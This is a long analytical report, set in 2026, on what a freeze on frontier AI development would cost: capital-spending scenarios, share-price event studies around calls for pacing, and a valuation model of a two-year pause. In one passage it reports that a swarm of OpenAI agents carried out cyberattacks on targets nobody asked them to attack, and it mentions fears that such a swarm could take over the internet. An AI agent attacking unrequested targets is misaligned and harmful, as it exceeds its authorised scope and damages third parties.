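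Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects that if progress slows, hyperscalers will "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Luria's precedent is Amazon, which built too many warehouses during the pandemic, then stopped building and kept filling the ones it had. Its cash flow surged.

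The comparison works for a single company with spare capacity, but data centers fill up much faster than warehouses did. If demand for existing models doubled every year, the chips freed by a research halt would cover the growth for only five months. Luria's forecast holds only if demand also slows sharply, or if the hyperscalers leave customers waiting and benefit from the higher prices.

Another reason to expect spending to continue, according to the technology analyst Dan Ives, is that Meta and other developers can catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down. Ives was writing about a voluntary slowdown, but his argument partly applies to a binding freeze. Unless the law also set a low limit on computing, a company that is behind could still train models up to the level of today's best. That spending would end once the company caught up.

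### Whether customers would keep paying for the same models

Both forecasts depend on an assumption about what Claude and ChatGPT customers are paying for. A freeze would not take away what these products can do today, but if customers are paying partly for what they will do next year, some of today's revenue depends on training too.

Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which has the better model, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. This is good evidence that a lab that stopped training alone would lose business, but weak evidence about a freeze on all labs, because customers who switch from one lab to another don't reduce the industry's revenue.

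The growth of the whole market is harder to explain without better models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI links the surge in demand to coding and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Earlier models did these jobs badly. If models stopped improving, the next large group of customers would have no reason to sign up, because today's models can't do their work.

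Prices would probably fall as well. Epoch AI finds that models anyone can download and run on a personal computer match the frontier within about a year, so under a freeze, leading labs would find it hard to keep their advantage as rivals' models kept improving. Labs have some room to absorb lower prices. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it had halved its prices and sold the same amount, it would have kept 70 cents of each remaining dollar, before marketing and partners' fees.

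Few of Anthropic's customers have committed to keep buying. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who pay for what they use. Sacra reports that contracts for future service were worth only $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than a single quarter's revenue.

Investors are paying for future models even more clearly than customers are. Altman told CNBC that it is rational to keep running losses for a good while as long as models keep improving, according to Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026). A freeze would remove that justification, although it would also remove most of the research spending behind the losses. thezvi notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company warned investors it would lose to rivals if it failed. A freeze on all companies would keep rivals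 from pulling ahead this way, but it would still undermine Anthropic's plan.

Even under a freeze, companies could spend years connecting existing models to their own data and reorganizing work around them. Demand for inference would therefore probably keep growing, but more slowly than the hyperscalers are planning for.

### One budget under three freezes

A single capital spending budget makes the three designs comparable. The assumptions are rough, and changing them changes the answer:

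- The hyperscalers plan to spend $800 billion in a year, as Capital Economics expects for 2026, and $100 billion of it has nothing to do with AI.
- Of the other $700 billion, 36% is for frontier R&D. That is about $250 billion, including about $40 billion for final runs.
- Without a freeze, the number of AI chips would triple during the year, as it did in 2025. A quarter of the existing chips do frontier R&D.
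- A chip costs the same whatever the company uses it for.
- Demand for inference grows exactly as fast as the hyperscalers had planned.

If training were capped just above today's largest run, companies would drop the $40 billion for final runs and keep spending the rest. This assumes labs would still find experiments worth paying for, which is plausible because better algorithms would keep improving models under the cap.

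A research halt removes the whole $250 billion. It also frees existing research chips for work that the hyperscalers meant to buy new chips for. For every 100 chips they have today, they planned to add 200. The halt frees 25 of the existing 100, which can replace 25 of the 200 new ones. This cuts the $700 billion by one-eighth, saving almost another $90 billion.

A construction halt would stop nearly all of the spending. The table includes $100 billion for replacing worn-out equipment in existing buildings, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill might not permit even that, because it would also ban upgrades.

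| Part of the budget ($ billion) | No freeze | Training cap | Research halt | Construction halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference and other AI | 450 | 450 | 360 | 100 |
| Not AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 760 | 460 | 200 |
| Cut | | 5% | 42% | 75% |

The low and high figures are fairly reliable because the law itself largely determines them. The middle one is less reliable because it depends on demand for inference and other uses, which accounted for 128 of the 200 chips that companies planned to add. If that demand grew only half as much as planned, companies would need 64 more chips, and the freed chips would supply 25 of them. Companies would buy the remaining 39 for about $140 billion, and the total cut in spending would reach 70%. Moderately disappointing sales would therefore make a research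 halt reduce spending almost as much as a construction halt, much as Luria predicts.

A research halt would cause no cut only if customers took all of the computing meant for research. Uses other than frontier R&D would then have to quadruple in a year, from 75 chips to 300, just as models stopped improving. Single companies have grown faster than that, but it is hard to believe that the whole industry would. Brookhart's forecast fits a training cap much better than a research halt.

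A very low cap, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, belongs nearer the middle column because it would stop many experiments as well as the final training runs. MIRI's treaty also restricts research.

None of these cuts would take full effect in the first year, because the hyperscalers have already committed to so many purchases. The cuts would also reduce GDP by less than their full amount, because some of the money buys imports. If three-quarters of it does, a $340 billion cut lowers US output by about $85 billion, or 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy. On the same assumption, the $600 billion cut from the construction halt would lower output by about 0.5%. The actual drop would probably be somewhat larger, because construction spending goes less to imports than server spending does.

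### Who loses sales and who keeps cash

Hyperscalers' savings would come out of their suppliers' revenue. In the research halt above, AI spending falls by almost half, and Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the makers of memory and networking gear would bear most of that drop. Investors distinguished between the two groups on September 14, 2026, when chipmakers' shares fell while Alphabet's and Microsoft's rose.

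The hyperscalers would gain cash. At this year's pace, the five companies bring in about $724 billion a year from operations, $76 billion less than the $800 billion budget. If spending fell to $460 billion, they would have $264 billion left over. The actual gain would be smaller, because they also rent computing to labs for research. Income like the $10.6 billion Microsoft received from OpenAI in 2025 would disappear unless the labs used the same machines to serve customers. Oracle would gain least, since it has long leases to pay and depends more on the labs.

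How much a freeze would hurt companies that rent out chips depends largely on whether their customers can cancel. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige it to pay unless the supplier breaks the contract, Tom's Hardware reports. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, from IBTimes UK, reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in planned spending in an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. After a research halt, Anthropic would probably drop the SpaceXAI contract and any short-term computing first, and move customers onto the chips it has to pay for anyway.

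Anthropic would get through the first year of a freeze without much trouble. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from September and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing. Later years would be harder, because its commitments up to the end of 2030 total $447.5 billion and it signed them expecting to sell much better models by then.

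## How markets moved when a slowdown was discussed

Share prices also provide evidence about the cost of a freeze. Investors have never faced one, but events on several days in 2025 and 2026 made slower AI progress or weaker demand for chips look more likely. The best-documented case is September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing.

### How an event study works

An event study compares how a share price moved after some news with how it would probably have moved without the news. Economists call the difference the abnormal return. They usually estimate the expected move from how much the share has moved with the whole market in the past. Suppose a chipmaker's shares tend to move 2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news, the shares would probably have fallen 2% anyway, so if they fall 5%, the abnormal return is −3%.

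The next step is to compare that number with the share's usual daily swings. An abnormal fall of 3% would be remarkable for a water company, but a chipmaker can have one in an ordinary week.

The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens that day. If investors saw the news coming, they will have sold some shares already, and the measured reaction will be too small. If other bad news arrives at the same time, the measured reaction may be too large. AI companies also make up nearly half of the S&P 500, so a slowdown scare can pull down the market itself, and subtracting the market's fall then removes part of the effect.

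### What Amodei called for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

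The plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, a step Anthropic promised to take at once. Labs in democratic countries, with help from their governments, would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

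Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said development needed to be curbed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*.

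Investors learned that the heads of the leading labs wanted slower progress, but nobody had stopped training. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson expects hyperscalers to stop building if progress slows, but he doubted that it would. Roytburg reports that Luria said of a moratorium on training, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

### Prices on September 14

Many accounts of the day quote intraday prices, taken before trading ended. Closing prices are a better measure because investors have had all day to absorb the news. The morning figures below come from Roytburg and from ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). The closing figures come from Hindustan Times, The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The chip index is the PHLX Semiconductor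 Index, which tracks the largest chip companies listed in the United States.

| Shares | Morning | Close |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.6% | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| Chip index | Almost −6% | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | +2% or more |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +2% or more |
| Meta | +1.4% | +2% or more |
| Autodesk (design software) | +4.4% | +7.8% |
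| Adobe (design software) | +3% | +5.3% |

The morning pattern held until the close and in some cases strengthened. Amazon was the exception among the big spenders, down about 1.6% in the morning.

The companies that fell most were suppliers to data center builders. Corning, Teradyne and Coherent, which supply AI hardware, each lost at least 12%. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, was down 8% at 10 a.m. Abroad, South Korea's main index fell 3.3% because of its two big memory-chip makers, and ASML, a Dutch maker of machines for chip factories, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

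SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of a slowdown, because news that OpenAI would probably postpone its listing came out the same weekend. That delay would make SoftBank wait longer for its money even if AI progress didn't slow.

More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Software makers such as Adobe recovered some of the value they had lost earlier in the year because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). These gains limited the index's fall to 0.48%, or about $330 billion at its July value of roughly $68 trillion.

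### Oil, interest rates and profit-taking

The effect of the slowdown discussion on markets is hard to isolate on September 14 because markets were also reacting to other news. An attack had closed an important Saudi oil pipeline, and oil came close to $110 a barrel in the morning before settling at $105.68, up 1%. The yield on the 10-year Treasury note, the interest rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years, briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw a roughly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

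Higher interest rates lower share prices, especially for companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies. Chip shares were also vulnerable because they had risen so much. Even after the day's fall, the chip index was up 84% over the past year. Art Hogan, a strategist at the brokerage B. Riley Wealth, thought investors who wanted to cash in some of those gains had a good excuse.

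If chip shares usually move twice as much as the market, the S&P 500's 0.48% fall would explain about one percentage point of the chip index's 5.9% fall, leaving an abnormal return of −4.9%. If the index's daily moves are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3%, they stay within 3% of their average on about two days in three. As a rough estimate, an unexplained fall of 4.9% or more would then happen by chance on one trading day in 20, or about once a month.

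The chip index was down about 5% or more at some point on June 4, July 1 and July 17, according to headlines listed with 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块遭遇重挫 费城半导体指数跌超5% AMD、闪迪跌逾10%* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Chip Stocks Regain Spark* reports that chipmakers also had their worst trading week in over a year in July, because investors thought the shares were too expensive. The size of the fall on September 14 is therefore not enough to show that the essay caused it.

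The split between winners and losers is better evidence that the essay moved prices. Expensive oil and rising interest rates don't explain why Nvidia lost 3.4% while Adobe gained 5.3%, but the prospect of slower AI progress does, because it would mean fewer chip orders and more time before AI could replace Adobe's products. It also explains the hyperscalers' gains, if investors expected them to keep their existing customers and spend less on new data centers. The essay probably moved prices within the market, but how much of the 5.9% it caused is uncertain.

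Not every gain fits this explanation. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose 14%, the most in the S&P 500, but the warnings about AI hackers would have helped its shares even without a slowdown. Meta had just launched Muse, an AI assistant that proved popular, so some of its gain may have been unrelated to Amodei.

### The following weeks

The S&P 500 fell another 0.4% on Tuesday, September 15. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move Mostly Lower On Higher Treasury Yields, Crude Oil Prices* (2026) attributes that fall to interest rates and oil, not AI. The two-day loss was 0.9% for the S&P 500 and 1.3% for the Nasdaq Composite, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 9/15/2026* (2026).

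The following Monday, September 21, the Nasdaq closed at a record high, 3% above its level before the essay, and the chip index rose 4.3% that day. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* says investors pointed to signs that AI spending was still growing. Another Straits Times report, *Nasdaq reaches record high close, AI stocks rally*, also credits the success of Meta's new assistant for the gains in chip shares. Nvidia's shares rose from about $211 on the day of the sell-off to about $229 two weeks later.

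The recovery might mean that investors had decided no slowdown was coming, or it might reflect the reversal of two competing causes, since oil had fallen to about $100 and the 10-year yield had dropped back below 5%. A week is also long enough for ordinary volatility to hide the effect of any one cause. If the chip index has a daily standard deviation of 3%, its standard deviation over five trading days is about 6.7% (3% times the square root of five), which is larger than the fall on September 14.

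Chip shares then fell much further for other reasons. The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* reports that the chip index lost about 15.7% over eight trading days in October, when investors worried about interest rates and how companies would pay for AI. Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain* puts the industry's total loss between October 6 and early November at $3.7 trillion.

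### Other episodes

The largest one-company shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had apparently needed far less computing than American ones. Nvidia fell 16%, and Broadcom, Amazon and Microsoft also fell, according to Free Systems' *AI's TACO Trade*. R1 raised the possibility that labs would need fewer chips, although it hadn't slowed AI down. A research halt would make that drop in demand certain for a time.

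Hyperscalers' spending kept climbing after the fall in share prices, so investors were wrong to expect weaker chip demand. An event study measures only what investors believe on the day.

The US government came closest to ordering a slowdown in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, including one called Fable. The news broke on Friday, June 12, and shares of Anthropic's partners Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon rose in the next full trading session. The market was rallying that day on news of a US-Iran deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and the rally could have hidden a small loss. The clearest fall was only 3.7%, in a thinly traded contract for betting on Anthropic's value.

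Withdrawing one lab's models is very different from a freeze, because Anthropic could still train new ones and its customers could switch to OpenAI. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi also expected the order to be brief, putting the chance of Fable's return at about 58% by the end of June and 74% by July 10. It returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

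The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI stopped training new models for a time after its agents' cyberattacks and has since resumed. This was the only one of these episodes in which frontier training actually stopped, but it is of little use for an event study because OpenAI has no listed shares and a pause at one lab can help its rivals.

On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Intel fell 5.45% that day and AMD 3.74%. NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery* attributes the declines to investors selling some of their chip shares after a strong week, and doesn't mention OpenAI. The chip index rose 1.3% the next day, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026). Chip shares would probably not have risen again so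 soon if investors had taken the shelved model as a sign of a lasting slowdown.

A much larger fall came on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. The Democrats had won in states where opposition to data centers was growing, and investors worried about limits on construction. Strategists at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could disrupt about 30% of the data-center capacity expected in 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips In Free Fall* (2026). Richter's *Bloodletting in Semiconductor Stocks* (2026) reports that the chip index was down about 6% early in the session and closed down 12.2%, its worst day since March 2020.

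Construction was not the only worry behind the stock market's fall on November 5, which would otherwise be the best evidence of how a construction halt would affect stocks. The phone-chip maker Qualcomm had given a weak forecast the night before, and investors were also worried about interest rates and the AI companies' debts, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the fall.

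On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to stop at each limit unless it could show that it had adequate safeguards, which makes this proposal closer to a freeze than Amodei's plan.

Chip shares rose anyway. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed at 8,708 on November 25, the day before Thanksgiving (AskTraders, *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*), and had passed 10,000 by December 3, a gain of about 15%. It fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*), but by then the proposal was four days old. The index was so volatile at the time that even a large reaction to the proposal would have been hard to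 see. In Thanksgiving week, it rose 14% on Monday, when Jensen Huang unexpectedly returned as Nvidia's chief executive, and fell almost 8% on Tuesday.

| Episode | Price move | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Nvidia −16% | Fear of cheaper rivals |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Partners' shares rose | US–Iran deal |
| Amodei's essay, September 14 | Chip index −5.9% | Oil, interest rates, profit-taking |
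| OpenAI's shelved model, September 28 | Intel −5.5%, AMD −3.7% | Profit-taking |
| Fear of construction limits, November 5 | Chip index −12.2% | Qualcomm's forecast, interest rates, debt |
| Proposed capability limits, November 30 | Chip index up about 15% from November 25 to December 3 | Large swings before and after |

### From a price change to the loss under a freeze

Even a perfectly measured reaction to the essay would not directly give the cost of a freeze, because investors were responding to a change in the odds. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a freeze and $60 with one. If investors think there is a 5% chance of a freeze, they will pay 95% of $100 plus 5% of $60, or $98. If some news raises the chance to 15%, they will pay $94. The price has fallen by $4, which is the ten-point rise in the probability times the $40 loss if the freeze happens:

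change in price = −(change in probability of a freeze) × (loss if it happens)

The price change is public, but the rise in the probability of a freeze and the loss a freeze would cause are not. An analyst who knew the rise in probability could divide the price change by it to find the loss. Otherwise, the same fall in prices could mean that a mild loss became much more likely or that a disastrous one became slightly more likely.

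The table applies the formula to September 14, assuming that the essay caused the whole fall in both indexes and that investors were reacting only to the chance of a freeze.

| Rise in the probability of a freeze | Implied loss on chip shares | Implied loss on the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Impossible (over 100%) | 48% |
| 2 points | Impossible (over 100%) | 24% |
| 6 points | 98% | 8% |
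| 10 points | 59% | 5% |
| 20 points | 30% | 2% |
| 50 points | 12% | 1% |

A freeze could therefore cost the S&P 500 1% to 8% of its value, or about $700 billion to $5.4 trillion, depending on a probability that nobody observed. If the essay caused only half of the falls, each possible loss in the table halves, and a three-percentage-point rise in the probability becomes just possible.

A share can't lose more than 100% of its value, so if fear of a freeze caused the entire 5.9% fall in chip shares, investors must have raised their estimate of the probability of a freeze by at least 5.9 percentage points. If they expected a freeze to cut chip shares by a more believable 60%, the rise must have been about ten points. That is a lot for one weekend, given that the essay rejected a halt and President Trump had already dismissed the need for one. Some of the fall must have had another cause,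 or investors were thinking of something milder than a freeze.

The hyperscalers' gains also suggest that investors expected a gradual slowdown, in which the companies would spend less and customers would keep coming, rather than a freeze. If the chance of a freeze had risen by ten percentage points, a 2% gain in Microsoft's shares would imply that a freeze would make the company 20% more valuable. That seems too high, because Microsoft would save money on data centers but lose much of the rent that OpenAI pays to train models.

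Once investors consider more than one kind of slowdown, the figures fit even more combinations. Suppose gradual pacing would cost chip shares 15% and a freeze would cost them 60%. Both of the following scenarios add up to 5.9%:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing becomes more likely by | 20 points (−3.0%) | 10 points (−1.5%) |
| A freeze becomes more likely by | 2 points (−1.2%) | 5 points (−3.0%) |
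| Interest rates and profit-taking | −1.7% | −1.4% |
| Total | −5.9% | −5.9% |

The share of the fall due to the freeze is two and a half times as large in Scenario B, and an observer who sees only prices can't tell which scenario applies.

The ratio between the losses is somewhat better evidence than their size, because the unknown probability is the same for both indexes and cancels out. On September 14 the chip index fell about 12 times as much as the S&P 500 in percentage terms. If the essay fully caused both falls, a similar slowdown would also make chip shares fall about 12 times as much as the overall market. But the ratio may not hold for a binding freeze. The S&P 500 fell so little because the hyperscalers and software companies rose, and a freeze severe enough to cause defaults or forced selling could pull them down too.

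Prices barely moved in June, which is as hard to interpret as a fall. Investors may have thought that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models would do little damage, or that it wouldn't last. Free Systems argues that they didn't sell because they had seen Trump back down before when share prices fell and expected him to do so again. The Kalshi odds fit this theory, though Free Systems admits that it is impossible to prove.

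If investors stay calm because they expect officials to back down, share prices give governments little warning of the losses that stricter rules would cause. Officials may take the calm as a sign that such rules would cost little. Prices would then fall only when investors realized that the government meant to keep the rules in place.

Prediction markets could supply the missing probability if enough people traded a contract on whether the United States would order a training freeze by a certain date. If the contract rose from 3% to 5% on the day of some news, and the news alone took 1% off the S&P 500, the implied loss from a freeze would be 50%. But with a change in probability this small, a one-point error would matter a great deal. If the true rise were three points, the implied loss would be 33%.

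## A model of the share-price loss from a pause

In May 2026, the investing blog Bayesian Investor published a model of what shares would be worth if a two-year pause happened. The fall in share prices on September 14 could not show how much a freeze would cost, because nobody knew how likely investors thought a freeze was. The model avoids that problem by assuming that the pause happens. It predicts that the S&P 500 would drop 27.8%, but the two-year delay itself explains little of that drop.

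### A delay and a slower path

Investors pay less for money they have to wait for. If they want a return of 10% a year, $110 due next year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. Economists call this conversion discounting. A share's price is the sum of the company's expected profits, each discounted at the yearly return *r* that investors want:

price = profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) + profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + profit in year 3 ÷ (1 + *r*)³ + …

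If profits grow at a steady rate *g* forever, the sum shrinks to a much shorter formula:

price = next year's profit ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Suppose a company will earn $10 per share next year, its profits grow 5% a year, and investors want a 10% annual return. Each share is worth $10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $200. A freeze could affect that value in two different ways.

| Case | Profits per share | Price | Loss |
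|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | $10, growing 5% a year | $200 | |
| Two-year delay | $10 for three years, then growing 5% a year | $183 | 9% |
| Permanently slower path | $10, growing 2.5% a year | $133 | 33% |

The company on the slower path earns more than the delayed one for the first five years. It still loses far more value, because earnings growing at 2.5% keep falling further behind earnings growing at 5% for decades afterward.

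Lower interest rates can offset some or all of the loss. If slower growth also led investors to accept a 9% return instead of 10%, the share on the slower path would be worth $154, a loss of 23%. At 7.5% there would be no loss, because *r* would have fallen by as much as *g*. Modeling a freeze therefore requires a good forecast of interest rates as well as profits.

### The scenario

The blogger owns AI shares and wanted to know how a pause would affect them and how much political opposition a pause would face. In the scenario, job losses and alarming accidents lead governments to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Development resumes in 2030, but investors don't know how fast regulators will let it proceed.

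The main assumptions are:

- Spending on training falls 90% at first. Computing gets cheaper as a result, and customers use more inference, which offsets part of the drop.
- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their usual speed during the pause, and at half of it afterward.
- Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the kind they want to stop. Robotics carries on much as before.
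- Without a pause, US economic growth climbs to 30% a year by 2040.
- Interest rates in 2029 are 7% with a pause and 11% without any regulation.
- Investors briefly overreact, partly because of margin calls.

The 90% cut makes this pause much closer to a research halt than to a training cap set just above today's largest run.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after a year |
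|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| AI labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion, and $12.7 trillion of it remains after a year. More than half of the recovery happens at companies outside AI, whose shares investors sold in the panic and then bought back. Hyperscalers lose the most in dollars, $7.5 trillion, but chipmakers and labs lose a larger percentage of their value.

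In the model, the four AI groups lose a combined $15.8 trillion on the first day, or 22% of the index's value. The AI boom has added roughly 27% of the index's current value, so the model implies that investors would lose about four-fifths of those gains that day. This loss is severe but not absurd for a 90% cut in training.

The hyperscalers' 34% loss is harder to believe, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose on September 14. Investors probably expected gradual pacing then, but a pause would save these companies even more on data centers than pacing would.

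### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

The blogger reran the model with one assumption changed at a time. The table gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Harshest case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's weight in economic growth (0.4 or 0.95) | −22.5% | −31.8% | 9.3 points |
| Training dependence (25% or 80%) | −22.2% | −31.2% | 9.0 points |
| Yearly growth in available computing (40% or 80%) | −24.1% | −30.8% | 6.7 points |
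| Speed of progress after the pause (75% or 30% of normal) | −24.5% | −30.3% | 5.8 points |
| Length of the pause (one or four years) | −27.5% | −29.6% | 2.1 points |
| Easy uses of AI still left (few or many) | −27.1% | −28.4% | 1.3 points |

Training dependence here means the share of AI's near-term economic value, not of spending, that depends on frontier training. The central case sets it at 50%. The index falls 18.9% when training dependence and AI's weight in growth are both at their lowest, and 35.9% when both are at their highest. The rough estimate based on labs' accounts puts frontier R&D at about 36% of new AI spending. If that were also a fair estimate of training dependence, the model would give a fall of around 25%.

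Extending the pause from one year to two adds only 0.3 points to the loss. If that pattern held for shorter pauses, even a pause of a few weeks would erase more than a quarter of the market's value. The first-day loss therefore comes mostly from things that a short pause would also set off, such as the panic, the collapse in training spending, and the expectation of strict rules afterward.

The model's forecasts of AI revenue show how much those later rules matter. Without a pause, revenue grows from $350 billion in 2025 to $200.6 trillion in 2040. A two-year delay alone would reduce the 2040 figure to $100.9 trillion, the no-pause forecast for 2038. Slower growth cuts that by almost three-quarters, to the model's forecast of $26 trillion.

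There is a reasonable case for treating a short pause this way, because on the day of the announcement investors don't know that it will end on time. Suppose they see a 30% chance that the rules will slow growth for good, which would lower the share price by 33% as above, and a 70% chance of a two-year delay, which would lower it by 9%. The share then falls about 16%, almost twice as much as it would if everyone believed the pause would end on time. In an online debate about a similar plan, one commenter expected a very large crash for this reason, while another replied that investors would also see a good chance of an early end. Governments could reduce the loss by credibly promising when and how training would resume. In the model, this would reduce the loss more than shortening the pause by a year.

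### An economy that grows 30% a year

The weakest assumption is the one about growth. An economy growing 30% a year doubles about every two years and eight months. The economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* put an average probability of 14% on rapid AI progress by 2030, and the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year even then. At that rate, US GDP would be $54.7 trillion in 2050. The pause model's AI companies alone would take in nearly four times as much a decade earlier. (The comparison is loose, because these companies also sell abroad and revenue isn't the same as GDP.)

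The blogger presents 30% growth as what markets would expect by 2028 rather than as a personal forecast, though the two are close. Bayesian Investor had predicted US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, and had given rapid progress a higher probability than any other superforecaster (someone picked for a record of accurate forecasts) in the same exercise. Two months after writing up the model, the blogger guessed in *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) that growth would reach 30% to 60% a year even with restrictions on AI. At that rate, the economy under restrictions would grow at least as fast as the model's economy does without them.

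Economists' median forecast for growth from AI may be too cautious, since companies' spending suggests faster growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter reason that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with their investment. They calculate that a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 would justify that investment. With further booms added, average economic growth rises from 2% to 7%, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. That is very fast, but less than a quarter of the rate in the pause model, and it depends on companies being right about their prospects.

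A share-price model should be based on what investors believe, whether or not they are right. If investors in 2028 expected 30% growth, the index would probably be far higher than it is now, unless rising interest rates held it down. The blogger's model starts from $72 trillion, only about 6% above the index's value in July 2026. None of its sensitivity tables varies the growth forecast directly, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

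Growth this fast also makes the simple pricing formula unusable, because it works only when *g* is smaller than *r*. In the model, AI revenue is still growing 40% a year in 2040, while interest rates are around 11%. If that growth never slowed, the present value of the revenue would be infinite. The model gets a finite answer by stopping in 2040, so its result depends heavily on the choice of end year. Before discounting, more than half of the revenue lost to the pause falls in 2039 and 2040.

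### Whether a pause would lower interest rates

The model assumes that interest rates would be four percentage points lower with a pause than without one, which reduces the fall in share prices. At a rate of 11%, $100 due in ten years is worth $35 today, compared with $51 at 7%.

The usual argument for such a gap is that people save less if they expect to be much richer or fear that AI will kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drops were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

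If good news about AI lowers interest rates, they may never reach 11% even without a pause. A pause would then do little to support share prices by lowering rates, and the model would understate the fall in share prices. The evidence is limited, because a model release is minor news compared with an economy growing 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi also found that rates did not rise after disappointing releases, so their results don't show that a pause would push rates up.

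A pause could still reduce the return that shareholders want by lowering the equity premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the boom raises this premium by 3 points and the safe interest rate by only 0.5 points. The total of 3.5 points is close to the four-point gap in the pause model. It isn't clear that a pause would reverse the rise in the equity premium, because uncertainty about what regulators would do next would be a new risk for investors.

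### AI labs in the index and a loss of $839 trillion

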